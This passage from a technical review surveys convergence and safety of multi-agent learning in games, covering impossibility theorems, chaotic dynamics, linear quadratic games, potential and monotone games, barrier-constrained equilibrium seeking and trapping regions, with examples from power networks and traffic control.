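The theorem has several exceptions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules converge in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum and potential games, where one player's rewards reveal the other's. Other uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria, in which players act as if they shared a signal. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in non-randomised policies whenever such an equilibrium exists.

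It is also unclear how typical the bad games are. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its own actions and at least one equilibrium needs no randomising. In all but a small fraction of these games, a simple rule leads to such an equilibrium: in each round, every player either switches to its best response or, with some probability, keeps its current action. This fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

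Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, seem to find the opposite. In games with random payoffs, they found that the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. But they studied a different learning rule in games with very many actions, while the proof by Johnston and colleagues requires few actions relative to the number of players. Neither result is direct evidence about power grids or traffic, whose rewards aren't random. Johnston and colleagues also give no bound on how long convergence takes.

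### Rules that may use everything

Sharing rewards removes Hart and Mas-Colell's obstacle, but another can remain. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) allows a learning rule to use every player's rewards. The rule must only be continuous, deterministic and without memory, so the current policies alone determine what happens next.

Their notion of convergence relies on chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges. They prove that for some game, no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent points. Some play in that game must therefore cycle, come to rest away from the equilibria, or leave an equilibrium, whichever rule the agents use.

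The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. Play from some starting points never reaches this loop. If the loop attracted all play, the learning rule would carry the whole space of policies continuously into a thin ring around it. The space and the ring would then need to have the same kind of holes, but only the ring has a hole. Similarly, a rubber disc can't be drawn onto its own rim without tearing. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, which describes the holes around a set that attracts or repels play.

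The theorem also holds for the looser target of approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, it holds for amounts up to about 0.09.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom worked on this theorem, qualify it in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They point out that the game is degenerate, meaning that it has more ties between best responses than almost all games do. The theorem also uses a strong notion of convergence, which treats the whole loop as a single target that play must approach uniformly. If play from each starting point only has to end at some equilibrium, the simple rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game.

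That rule is of little use to a learner, which would have to know an equilibrium in advance. Finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, for which no fast general method is known. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real barrier is computation. They expect that if a rule always reached an equilibrium and each of its steps were quick to compute, every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly. They prove this for rules that move straight to an equilibrium, but the general conjecture remains open.

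The qualified theorem is less discouraging for network design than the original. It allows coordinated rules that converge, but someone must gather the agents' rewards and may have to do a very large computation.

### Chaos in a children's game

Learning that never settles can still be predictable, as the circles in matching pennies are. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that rock-paper-scissors can lack even that regularity. Each player makes an action more frequent in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average:

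dx_i/dt = x_i × (payoff of action i − average payoff)

A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A tie is worth ε to player 1 and −ε to player 2, so the game is always zero-sum. At equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

The simulated players followed regular paths around the equilibrium when ε = 0, but some paths became chaotic when ε = 0.5. In one run, player 1 started with 50% rock, 1% paper and 49% scissors, and the gap between two almost identical starts grew at an average rate of 0.062 per unit of time. An error in the starting policies would therefore grow tenfold every 37 units. When player 1 started with 5% paper instead, the motion was regular. Sato and colleagues report that regular and chaotic paths are finely interwoven, so nobody can tell in advance which kind a given start will produce.

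*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) points out that this evidence comes from simulation. The failure to settle has a firmer basis, because the zero-sum equations conserve a quantity, much as planetary motion conserves energy, so the agents cannot approach the equilibrium.

The players' long-run average payoffs equal those at the equilibrium, although the payoffs fluctuate more. This result depends on the game being zero-sum. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) studies agents whose interests are closely aligned and who learn with fixed step sizes. When their behavior is chaotic, they persistently fail to coordinate and use shared resources inefficiently, so their average results are worse than at equilibrium. Road traffic is closer to this case than to rock-paper-scissors, because every driver gains if drivers spread out.

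Chaos also limits what engineers can learn from testing. Simulating learning agents from one starting point may reveal little about the policies they would reach from another, so a safety argument has to cover every policy the constraints permit.

### When an equilibrium repels learners

In a physical network, agents usually choose from a continuous range of actions. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for whether an equilibrium of a game with continuous actions attracts gradient learners. The test is based on how each agent's gradient changes with its own action and with the other agent's.

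Suppose agent 1 chooses x₁ to minimise ½x₁² − 2x₁x₂, and agent 2 chooses x₂ to minimise ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂. If either chooses zero, zero is also the other's best choice, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. When both follow their own gradients, their actions change as

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁

These equations are the same as those of the uncontrolled symmetric network in the first counterexample, but the variables are now the agents' choices rather than physical states. Equal deviations grow here too, so the learners leave the equilibrium. If each action must stay between −1 and 1, the learners settle at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both have lower costs there than at the origin, so failing to reach a particular equilibrium can benefit everyone.

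Learners can also settle at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the dynamics are dx₁/dt = 0.5x₁ − 2x₂ and dx₂/dt = 2x₁ − x₂. At the origin, agent 1's choice is worse than any nearby choice, given what agent 2 does. Small deviations still die out because agent 2's reactions push agent 1 back. If agent 1 learns three times as fast, the origin becomes unstable. Chasnov and colleagues prove that when two agents each choose one number, changing their learning rates can't destabilize a stable point that is also a Nash equilibrium. Changing the rates can destabilize such a point when there are more numbers to choose.

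### Linear quadratic games

The result closest to networked control comes from Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*. Their agents act on one shared physical state z,

z(t+1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

and each uses a linear feedback policy u_i = −K_i z. Each agent adjusts K_i by gradient descent on its own cost, a sum over all future steps of squared states and squared effort. This is the standard model of a controlled linear system, except that the agents have separate costs. Matching pennies has no physical state, whereas here an agent affects the other's cost by changing the state that both must live with.

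Policy gradient finds the best policy in this setting when there is only one agent. For several agents, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that all the gradients vanish only at Nash equilibria, so learners can't settle anywhere else. They also prove that if an equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts in some directions and repels in others, learners that start at random near it have zero probability of converging to it. If a game's only equilibrium is a saddle, the policies almost never settle.

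To see how often this happens, they generated games with two state variables and two agents. Agent 1's costs and its effect on the state stayed fixed:

- B₁ = (1, 1), with weights of 0.01 and 1 on the two squared states and 0.01 on squared effort.
- B₂ = (b, 1), with weights of 1 and q on the two squared states and r on squared effort.

For each setting of b, q and r, they drew 1,000 matrices A, with every entry uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game and checked numerically whether it was a saddle.

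Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had such an equilibrium. The highest share came at b = 0, q = 0.01 and r of about 0.35. When b = 0, agent 2 can push only the second state variable directly but cares more about the first, which may help explain the conflict. Mazumdar and colleagues report at least 5% for every q and r they tried with b = 0, but no cases when they varied b between −0.5 and 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. These results are hard to reconcile, because b = 0, q = 0.01 and r = 0.1 falls within both sets of tests.

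They then ran the learning process in two of the games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium and using a step size of 0.05. In both, the policies moved away from the equilibrium and converged to a limit cycle, a closed loop that they kept repeating. In one game, the fastest-growing deviation from the equilibrium increased by about 1% per update, doubling in about 66 updates. Unlike the outward spiral in matching pennies, these cycles can persist however small the steps are. The average policies didn't match the equilibrium either.

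The percentages don't measure how often learning fails in real networks, because the matrices were random, each agent observed the whole state, and neither had a safety constraint. In the symmetric, weakly coupled network that Jiang and colleagues simulated, the learners did settle. But learning sometimes failed to converge even in the small games with simple dynamics that Mazumdar and colleagues studied, so more complicated dynamics are no reason to expect convergence.

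### What moving policies do to the state

None of these theorems shows that a network becomes unsafe or unstable when its agents keep learning. In the linear quadratic games, an agent's cost is finite only if the agents' policies together stabilise the state. So if the costs remain finite throughout a cycle, every set of policies in it would stabilise the network if the agents stopped learning and kept those policies.

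But switching between stabilising policies can destabilise the state. Suppose learning alternates between two joint policies that give

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t)

and

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t).

Under either policy alone, every disturbance eventually dies out. If the agents switch between the two at every step, most disturbances grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. If each policy lasts five steps or more, the state returns to zero. Agents that never settle can be harmless as long as they change their policies slowly compared with the physical system.

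Some local constraints, such as the slope limits for voltage control and the energy account, remove this dependence on speed because their guarantees hold while the policies change. A constraint that only requires each policy to be stabilising when held fixed does not remove it.

### Learners with memory

Hart and Mas-Colell's players react only to the current policies. More recent work allows higher-order learning rules, in which an agent keeps extra information, such as a trend or a forecast. In matching pennies, a very simple forecast is enough. Let each player assume that the other's last change will repeat, and respond to the predicted probability instead of the current one:

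p ← p + 0.3(2q − q_previous)

q ← q − 0.3(2p − p_previous)

The distance from the equilibrium now shrinks by about 5% per update in the long run instead of growing by 4.4%. Neither player needs to know the other's rewards.

Toonsi and Shamma (2026) prove a much more general result in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. If a finite game has an equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability, and that equilibrium satisfies a regularity condition that also isolates it from other equilibria, then some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it from nearby starting points. Earlier work had found such a rule for Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player game. The original obstacle to convergence was therefore the combination of hidden rewards and no memory.

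However, the rule has to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma also show that for some pairs of games, any higher-order rule that is stable at one game's fully mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. An agent can learn some equilibria only if its memory is itself unstable, meaning that the memory's contents would grow without limit if left alone. Such a learner may fail to find the best response even when nothing around it changes, which makes it a poor choice for a controller.

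Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, identify equilibria that no stable memory of a standard kind can rescue. Their learners score each action by adding up its past payoffs and the output of a linear filter. Near an equilibrium, deviations can grow at a rate s if

λ(1/s + g(s)) = 1

where λ is an eigenvalue that describes the game and g describes the filter. If λ is a positive real number, the left side is very large when s is just above zero and falls towards zero as s increases. It must equal 1 somewhere in between, so some deviation always grows.

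This happens, for example, when drivers gain by choosing the same side of the road and the equilibrium is for half of them to choose each side. Nobody would want learners to stay there, but the condition concerns only λ, so it also covers equilibria that a designer might want. A stable memory can make the equilibrium unstable even in contractive games, where payoffs counteract any change in play. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that if the filter isn't passive, there is such a game with three actions.

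Their solution is to stop requiring an exact Nash equilibrium. If old payoffs gradually fade from the scores, learners can settle at a logit equilibrium, where better actions are more likely but every action keeps some probability. In matching pennies, moving each probability 5% of the way back to one half at every update has a similar effect, just enough to turn the outward spiral into a slow inward one. This introduces a small error. If different rewards moved the equilibrium to 60% heads for one player and 50% for the other, but left the gradients otherwise unchanged, the players would settle at about 59.7% and 51.6%.

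## Games in which constrained learners settle or stay bounded

The impossibility theorems show only that no learning rule works in every game. A particular network may still have a structure that makes simple learning rules settle, or at least stay bounded.

### Potential games

In a potential game, one function Φ of all the agents' policies records the gain from every unilateral change. If agent i switches from π_i to π_i′ while the others keep their policies π_−i, then

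V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i)

where V_i is agent i's expected total reward. When each agent follows the gradient of its own reward, all of them together climb Φ, even if none of them knows that Φ exists. With small enough steps Φ keeps rising, so the policies can't cycle.

Matching pennies fails this test. If the loser switches sides after every round, each switch raises that player's payoff by 2 points, and four switches bring play back to where it began. Φ would have to rise by 8 points over the cycle and still end at its starting value, which is impossible.

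Φ can be high when the result is bad for the group. In the game of gentle and hard corrections, a unit always gains 1 point by switching to hard, so Φ is 0 if both are gentle, 1 if one is hard and 2 if both are. Learners climb to the outcome where both are hard, although both would do better if they stayed gentle. Φ can also have several peaks. The two agents with costs ½x₁² − 2x₁x₂ and ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂ also play a potential game. Its Φ has a saddle at the equilibrium that repelled them and peaks at the corners where they settled.

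In a potential game, a limit on each agent's own policy does not prevent the agents from settling. A learner that cuts its updates short at the limit still makes only moves that raise the potential Φ, so the agents settle where no small permitted change would benefit any of them.

### When the agents share a constraint

Constraints that depend on several agents at once are harder to handle. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) studies potential games in which the agents' actions also change a shared state and the expected total of a joint cost must stay below a limit.

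The counterexample has two agents that each choose A or B. Each receives a reward of 3 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 2 if they differ. Choosing B together has a cost of 1, and the expected cost may be at most ½. If the agents choose B with probabilities p and q, each agent's expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq, and the constraint is pq ≤ ½.

Suppose p and q are both 0.6, so the expected cost is 0.36. Each agent could raise its own probability to 0.83 without breaking the limit if the other stays at 0.6. If both do so, the expected cost rises to 0.69.

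A common remedy is to subtract λ times the cost from every reward and let the agents learn without a constraint. For a single agent, the right λ gives the best permitted reward. In this game, the best permitted reward is 3.09, at p = q = 0.71, and no λ leads to it. If λ is below 1, the agents do best by always choosing B, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, they do best by always choosing A, which earns only 3. At λ = 1 the two are equally good, so learners might choose either. If both agents followed the same coin toss, they could meet the limit and earn 3.5 on average, but agents that randomise independently can't do this.

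Alatur and colleagues instead have the agents take turns, starting from a joint policy that meets the constraint. In each round, every agent finds a permitted reply to the others' current policies that is within ε/2 of its best, and only the agent with the largest gain switches. The process stops when no gain exceeds ε/2, so each switch raises Φ by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Φ can't rise by more than nH, so there are at most 2nH/ε switches. At the end, no agent can gain more than ε by a permitted change. For four agents, 24 steps and ε = 0.5, this takes at most 384 rounds.

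If the agents don't know how the state responds to their actions, the number of samples they need grows as H⁸/(ε³ζ²) if they can query a simulator, and as H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²) if they must explore by acting and stay within the limit throughout. Here ζ is the margin by which any one agent can satisfy the constraint whatever the others do, and c is a margin, no larger than ζ, that the agents already know how to achieve. Requiring a positive ζ is demanding. The symmetric two-agent network with weak actuators fails a condition of this kind, because an agent whose neighbour is at the edge of its range can't keep its own state within limits.

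In a test on a four-by-four grid, two robots had to reach a target with at most a 10% chance of colliding, and the turn-taking method settled close to that limit. Penalizing collisions instead could produce a policy under which the robots always collided.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes the need for agents to take turns. Each agent sees only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. If the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent takes a gradient step to improve its own reward. Otherwise, it takes one to lower the cost. A penalty keeps each agent near its last saved policy, and the agents save new policies after each batch of steps. Because all the agents see the same cost, their separate steps add up to a single step on either the potential Φ or the constraint.

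With exact gradients, the method needs a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁴. With sampled ones, it needs ε⁻⁷ samples, so halving ε takes 128 times as many. The conditions are strict:

- All agents have the same cost function and the same limit.
- They start from a joint policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare.
- From any such policy, another one nearby satisfies the constraint by a fixed margin.
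- All of them run the same algorithm and save their policies from the same randomly chosen step.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the saved joint policies is an approximate equilibrium. It doesn't identify which one or guarantee that the agents stay there, so the result is weaker than learning stability.

It can also be hard to tell whether a game with a changing state is a potential game. In one simulation by Jordan and colleagues, a factory earns 4 from dirty production and 2 from clean production. If any factory pollutes, the air is polluted in the next round, and every factory then pays a tax of 4. This isn't a potential game if policies can react to the state, although the paper treats it as one. Two rounds starting in clean air are enough to show this. Factory 1 produces cleanly in clean air and must choose what to do in polluted air, while factory 2 produces cleanly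 in polluted air and must choose what to do in clean air. If factory 2 pollutes, factory 1 gains 2 by polluting in the next round. If factory 2 doesn't, the air stays clean and factory 1's choice has no effect. In a potential game, factory 1's choice would therefore have to change factory 2's gain from polluting by 2. But polluting costs factory 2 a net 2 whatever factory 1 chooses. The mismatch remains under the random stopping time that the paper uses. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the simulated factories settled.

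### Rosen's condition

Potential games need exact equalities between the agents' effects on each other, which a small change in one reward can break. J. Ben Rosen published a sturdier condition in 1965. Suppose each agent chooses a number x_i from an interval to minimise a cost J_i that is convex in x_i, and let F_i be the derivative of J_i with respect to x_i. Rosen's condition requires positive weights r_i such that, for any two different joint choices x and y,

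Σ r_i (x_i − y_i)(F_i(x) − F_i(y)) > 0.

A strictly monotone game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and agents that continuously follow their own gradients converge to it.

Take two agents with costs

J₁ = ½x₁² + a x₁x₂ and J₂ = ½x₂² + b x₁x₂.

If the two joint choices differ by d₁ and d₂, the sum in Rosen's condition is

r₁d₁² + (r₁a + r₂b)d₁d₂ + r₂d₂².

This is always positive if (r₁a + r₂b)² is less than 4r₁r₂, and suitable weights exist exactly when ab < 1.

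| a and b | ab | What happens when each choice must stay between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and −2 | 4 | Equilibria at the origin and two corners; learners leave the origin |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | One equilibrium, and learners converge to it |
| 2 and −2 | −4 | One equilibrium, and learners spiral into it |

The product ab is like the product of gains around a loop in the small-gain theorems, except that its sign matters. Strong mutual influence is harmless if the agents push each other in opposite directions, as in the network whose coupling energy cancelled.

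The agents can learn at different speeds. If agent i follows its gradient at speed s_i, the weighted squared distance to the equilibrium, Σ (r_i/s_i)(x_i − x_i*)², still falls, even with limits on each agent's own choice. If the agents move in discrete steps, though, the step size matters. With a = 2 and b = −2, two agents that take equal steps converge only if the step size is below 0.4. In matching pennies, Rosen's sum is zero, so nothing pulls the players toward the equilibrium to offset the outward drift from fixed steps.

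### Passive learning rules in contractive games

For large populations, such as drivers choosing between roads, the corresponding property is contraction. Let x be the list of shares of the population that use each strategy, and P(x) the list of payoffs. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025), in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, use the standard definition, in which a game is contractive if

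(x − y)ᵀ(P(x) − P(y)) ≤ 0 for all x and y,

and strictly contractive if the two sides are equal only when x = y. Broadly, strategies get worse as more agents adopt them. Suppose one road takes 10 + 20x₁ minutes and another takes 15 + 10x₂. The only equilibrium is an even split, when both take 20 minutes. If 70% of drivers use the first road, it takes 24 minutes and the second takes 18.

This road game is also a potential game, but contractive games and potential games only partly overlap. Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, note that every game with a concave potential is contractive, and that some zero-sum games are contractive but have no potential. Choosing which side of the road to drive on has a potential but isn't contractive, because each side gets better as more drivers use it.

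Abdelraouf and colleagues explain convergence with an energy argument like the one for microgrids. The learning rule takes in payoffs p and puts out shares x. It is passive, in their sense, if for every fixed choice x̄ it has a storage function V, never negative, with

dV/dt ≤ pᵀ(x − x̄).

The right-hand side is the learner's payoff minus what x̄ would have earned. So over any period, the learner earns at most V(0) less than the best fixed choice would have. Game theorists call this shortfall regret.

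A strictly contractive game drains this storage. If x̄ is the equilibrium x*, then

P(x)ᵀ(x − x*) < P(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≤ 0.

The first step uses contraction and the second uses the definition of an equilibrium. V therefore falls until the population reaches x*. With 70% of drivers on the first road, the game's contribution is −24 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.2 = −1.2, so V falls at a rate of at least 1.2.

The replicator rule, which produced chaos in rock-paper-scissors, is passive in this sense, and so is projected gradient ascent. Several other rules satisfy related versions of passivity, including Smith's rule, under which drivers switch to a better road at a rate proportional to the time saved.

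Abdelraouf and colleagues state that convergence is global, but a replicator population never adopts a strategy that nobody uses. If every driver starts on the first road, they all stay there and take 30 minutes, although the empty road would take 15. Hankins and colleagues point out that the replicator rule can stop where agents could still do better. Zero-sum games are contractive but not strictly so, and they dissipate no energy, so the standard rules cycle in them. Rules with memory that converge in these games can also keep their regret bounded.

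Delay causes more trouble. Abdelraouf and colleagues give the replicator rule two actions with payoffs sin t and −sin t, so that any fixed choice earns zero on average. When the rule receives the payoffs through a filter that lags behind them, it keeps moving towards an action that is about to get worse, and loses 0.106 per unit of time. A similar lag can destabilise the road example. If drivers correct an uneven split at a rate of 10% a day but react to travel times more than about 16 days old, the split swings ever more widely until it reaches its limits. Delay does not always prevent convergence, since Hankins and colleagues prove it for a class of games with averaged or approximately delayed payoffs, but the proof has to account for the delay.

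Park and Bezerra (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Finite-Population Games*, note that the theory also usually assumes exact payoffs and an infinite population, which are unrealistic in engineering. They simulated 10 to 40 agents that divided themselves among three tasks, with a delay of 10 time units, and only one agent in ten could see the true payoffs. A rule that holds choices near a reference distribution kept the backlog of work lower and steadier than Smith's rule did. However, they set the reference to the equilibrium itself, and they gave the rule a revision rate one-tenth of that used for Smith's rule. The comparison therefore shows little about how well agents would find an unknown equilibrium.

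### Generalized Nash equilibria and a price for the shared limit

When agents share a constraint, each agent's permitted choices depend on what the others do. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a joint choice from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice while still satisfying the shared constraint. Games of this kind often have many such equilibria. Suppose two units draw currents x₁ and x₂ through a line with a capacity of 1, and each unit minimizes ½(x_i − 1)², which is lowest when it draws the whole capacity. Every split of the full capacity is a generalized Nash equilibrium, including 0.9 and 0.1, because neither unit can draw more without overloading the line.

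Local filters can make the agents stop at an arbitrary one of these. If each unit's filter forbids it to draw more when the line is full, the units keep whatever split they reach first. The line is safe and the learning settles, but the unit that started with the larger share keeps it.

A variational equilibrium is the special case in which all agents face the same price for the shared resource. Here that means 0.5 each, at a price of 0.5. Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, designed a method that reaches this kind of equilibrium without breaking the constraint on the way. The constraint is Σ g_j x_j ≤ H, and player i changes its choice by

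dx_i/dt = −∂J_i/∂x_i − g_i λ_i

where λ_i ≥ 0 is the player's current price. At every moment, the players solve small quadratic programs whose solutions keep the prices low while ensuring that

d/dt (Σ g_j x_j) ≤ α(H − Σ g_j x_j).

This is the barrier condition for the shared limit. A second variable builds up while neighbouring players' prices differ and pushes those prices towards a common value. If the units are at 0.9 and 0.1 and both prices reach 0.5, the first unit cuts back at a rate of 0.4 while the second increases at the same rate, so the line stays exactly full.

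Meng and colleagues prove that the choices never break the constraint and converge to the variational equilibrium if α > θ²/(4μ). Here μ is the strength of the restoring force in the game, and θ bounds how fast the gradients can change. For the two units μ = θ = 1, so α must exceed 0.25. The proof makes these demands on the game:

- Each player's cost is smooth and convex in its own choice.
- The gradients satisfy a stronger form of Rosen's condition with equal weights, in which the sum is at least μ‖x − y‖².
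- The shared constraints are linear, none is redundant, and some joint choice satisfies them with room to spare.
- The players start within the constraints.

Each player must know its own cost, its own term in the constraint and everyone's current choices, and must exchange prices with its neighbours over a connected network. In a second version, players see only their neighbours' information and estimate the other choices. The constraint still holds throughout, but the proof needs a larger α. For four players that each have the cost above and can all communicate with one another, the required α rises from 0.25 to at least 34. A large α lets the players approach the limit quickly, so a computer that updates them in steps must use short steps. At α = 34, a step longer than about 0.03 time units could push the total past the limit.

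The safety proof also implicitly requires the players to communicate. Each player's price depends on its neighbours' prices at the same moment, so the players have to agree on all the prices before anyone moves. If some players use old prices, terms that should cancel in the proof no longer do.

Meng and colleagues simulated four companies selling in three markets of limited capacity. A standard price-based method exceeded a capacity limit at the start, while both versions of the new method stayed within the limits. All three methods reached the equilibrium. The researchers also extend the method to players that control their choices indirectly, for instance through an acceleration. Their theorem for this case accounts only for the starting position, but the starting velocity matters too. A player just inside the limit and moving rapidly towards it will cross the limit before any finite acceleration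 can stop the player.

The theorem assumes that players know their exact gradients and move in continuous time, whereas reinforcement learners estimate gradients from noisy trials and update in steps. Meng and colleagues leave discrete time as an open problem. The method also relies on honesty, because a unit that set its own price to zero would take the line's whole capacity if the other unit backed off to keep the line safe.

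### Trapping regions

If a network has none of these structures, a designer can give up on convergence and ask only for bounds. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, write simultaneous learning as

x ← x + γU(x)

where x contains all the agents' policies, U(x) is the direction in which their learning rules move them, and γ is the learning rate. A closed, bounded set of joint policies is a trapping region if one update from any point in the set ends strictly inside it. Learning that starts there can never leave. If the region is also convex, it contains at least one point where all the agents would stop.

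For a small enough γ, only the boundary needs checking, because learners can't jump over it. If the region is a box, with an upper and a lower limit on each policy parameter, U must point inwards on every face. The learning rate is small enough if

γ < m/(LM)

where m is the smallest inward push on any face, L bounds how fast U changes, and M is the largest component of U anywhere in the box.

Suppose U₁ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ and U₂ = −x₂ + 0.5x₁, and both policies should stay between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1, U₁ is at most −0.5, so the box is a trapping region. With m = 0.5 and L = M = 1.5, the formula permits learning rates up to 0.22. If the coupling is raised to 2, U₁ is +1 at the corner (1, 1) and the box is no longer a trapping region. Testing each agent with its neighbour fixed at zero would show an inward push of 1 in both cases. The test has to use the joint learning dynamics, so it isn't a local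 check, even though the limits are local.

Whether learners stay inside a region also depends on its shape. When matching-pennies learners move each probability 5% of the way back to one half at every update, those that start inside any disc centered on the equilibrium stay inside it. This isn't true of any square, because learners that start at one of its corners leave it at first.

Self-interested agents have less reason to leave a trapping region than to break a hard limit on their policies, though a hard limit would also keep them in a box and would need no test. Gradient learners are pushed inward at the edge of a trapping region because each agent's own reward improves as it moves away from the edge. No agent therefore gains by a small step outside, as long as the others stay in the region.

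Czechowski and Oliehoek give two methods for checking a box. The first needs a formula for U and a value for L. It evaluates U at the centre of each face and rejects the box if the push there is outwards. If the push is inwards by more than L times half the face's diameter, the whole face passes. Otherwise the program cuts the face in half and repeats the test on each piece. The second method is for learning rules that engineers can only simulate. It tests a grid of points on every face, so it can miss an outward push between those points.

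They demonstrate the first method on a simplified generative adversarial network, a pair of learners in which one produces imitations and the other tries to detect them. The learners control one number each, ψ and θ, and minimise

ψ⁴ + εψθ and θ⁴ − εψθ.

The only equilibrium, (0, 0), repels gradient learners for every ε and every learning rate, and they end up circling it. The box from −0.1 to 0.1 still passed the program's test for ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, but failed at 0.05.

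The last success, at ε = 0.04, is a rounding error. The push at the upper limit of ψ is weakest at a corner, where it equals 4(0.1)³ − 0.1ε. That is exactly zero in this case, so the program reported a permitted learning rate of 10⁻¹⁷. Its limits for the other three cases, between 0.0017 and 0.0079, are much stricter than necessary, since the formula gives limits of 4.6, 2.4 and 0.95.

This example also exaggerates the failure to converge. With infinitely small steps the learners would converge, and with small steps they circle very close to the equilibrium. At ε = 0.01 and the published learning rate of 0.0046, the circle has a radius of about 0.0003, while the trapping region extends to 0.1.

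Czechowski and Oliehoek tested the second method on a more practical problem. Four traffic-light controllers, 200 metres apart in a square, each divide a 60-second cycle between two directions. Each learns to reduce the time vehicles spend on its own incoming roads. The designers want every direction to get at least 20 seconds of green, so the box lets each controller give its first direction between 20 and 40 seconds. They tested 125 points on each of the box's eight faces in a traffic simulator, and the learning pushed inwards at all 1,000. Four learning runs that started on the boundary also stayed inside. The check took half an hour on 32 processors, and 500 steps of each learning run took about eight hours.

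The paper concludes that learning never leaves the box, but testing a grid of settings doesn't prove this. Neighbouring test points are 5 seconds apart, so some settings are more than 4 seconds from any tested one. The paper's theorem makes the result rigorous only if U changes slowly enough between test points, and the paper gives no bound on how fast U changes here. The result also depends on the traffic, which followed one fixed pattern.

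The number of test points grows exponentially with the number of agents. The same grid for ten intersections needs 39 million points, and checking them would take the same computers over two years even if each simulation took no longer. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could approve learning algorithms in advance by checking for trapping regions. It would have to approve the algorithms as a group and check again whenever an owner changed one or a new intersection joined.

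### Which networks qualify, and how to check

Competition for something that gets worse with use, such as road space, is a good candidate for a monotone game and often for a potential game. Voltage regulation by inverters can also qualify. Suppose each inverter picks a fixed amount of reactive power u_i to minimise its own squared voltage error plus a penalty on effort, and the errors respond as v = v₀ − Xu. Inverter i's gradient changes with u_j in proportion to X_ii X_ij. Dividing each inverter's row of the matrix of these derivatives by X_ii gives X with positive numbers added to its diagonal, which is symmetric and positive definite. Rosen's condition therefore holds with weights 1/X_ii, and the inverters' gradients are, up to those weights, the gradient of a common function. If their steps are small enough, the inverters settle even though no inverter's objective includes the others'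 voltages.

This changes if agents learn feedback policies instead of fixed settings. In the linear quadratic games that ended in limit cycles, an agent's expected cost is not a quadratic function of the feedback gains. Even in the symmetric linear game, uniqueness is unproved for three or more agents whose effort is costly. Designers of such a network should assume that it belongs to none of the convergent classes until they verify otherwise.

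An engineer can check for these properties by nudging each agent's policy in turn and recording how every agent's gradient changes. With n agents that each learn one number, n nudges fill an n × n matrix. If some positive scaling of the rows makes the matrix symmetric, the agents climb a common function near that point. If some positive scaling of the rows makes the sum of the cost matrix and its transpose positive definite, Rosen's condition holds there. The engineer must repeat the test across the whole permitted range, using the same scaling everywhere, and the agents must report their gradients honestly.

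Rosen's condition holds if each agent's gradient always responds more strongly to its own choice than to all the other agents' choices combined, with fixed bounds on both responses. Each agent can check this using only local information. In the two-player example, it means that a and b both lie between −1 and 1. An agent that fails the test can pass it by adding a penalty ½kx_i² to its own cost, with k large enough to make up the difference. This penalty is a local constraint on learning that guarantees convergence to a single equilibrium if the steps are small and the choices are fixed settings. However, it also moves the equilibrium, and k has to rise as more neighbours connect.

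## Simulation experiments with barrier-constrained learners

The theorems cover simple models or networks with a special structure. Simulations can test barrier constraints on neural-network policies in crowded traffic, where few proofs apply. In these simulations, the constraints prevent most, and sometimes all, collisions. The simulations give much weaker evidence about whether a network returns to its operating point or whether separate learners converge.

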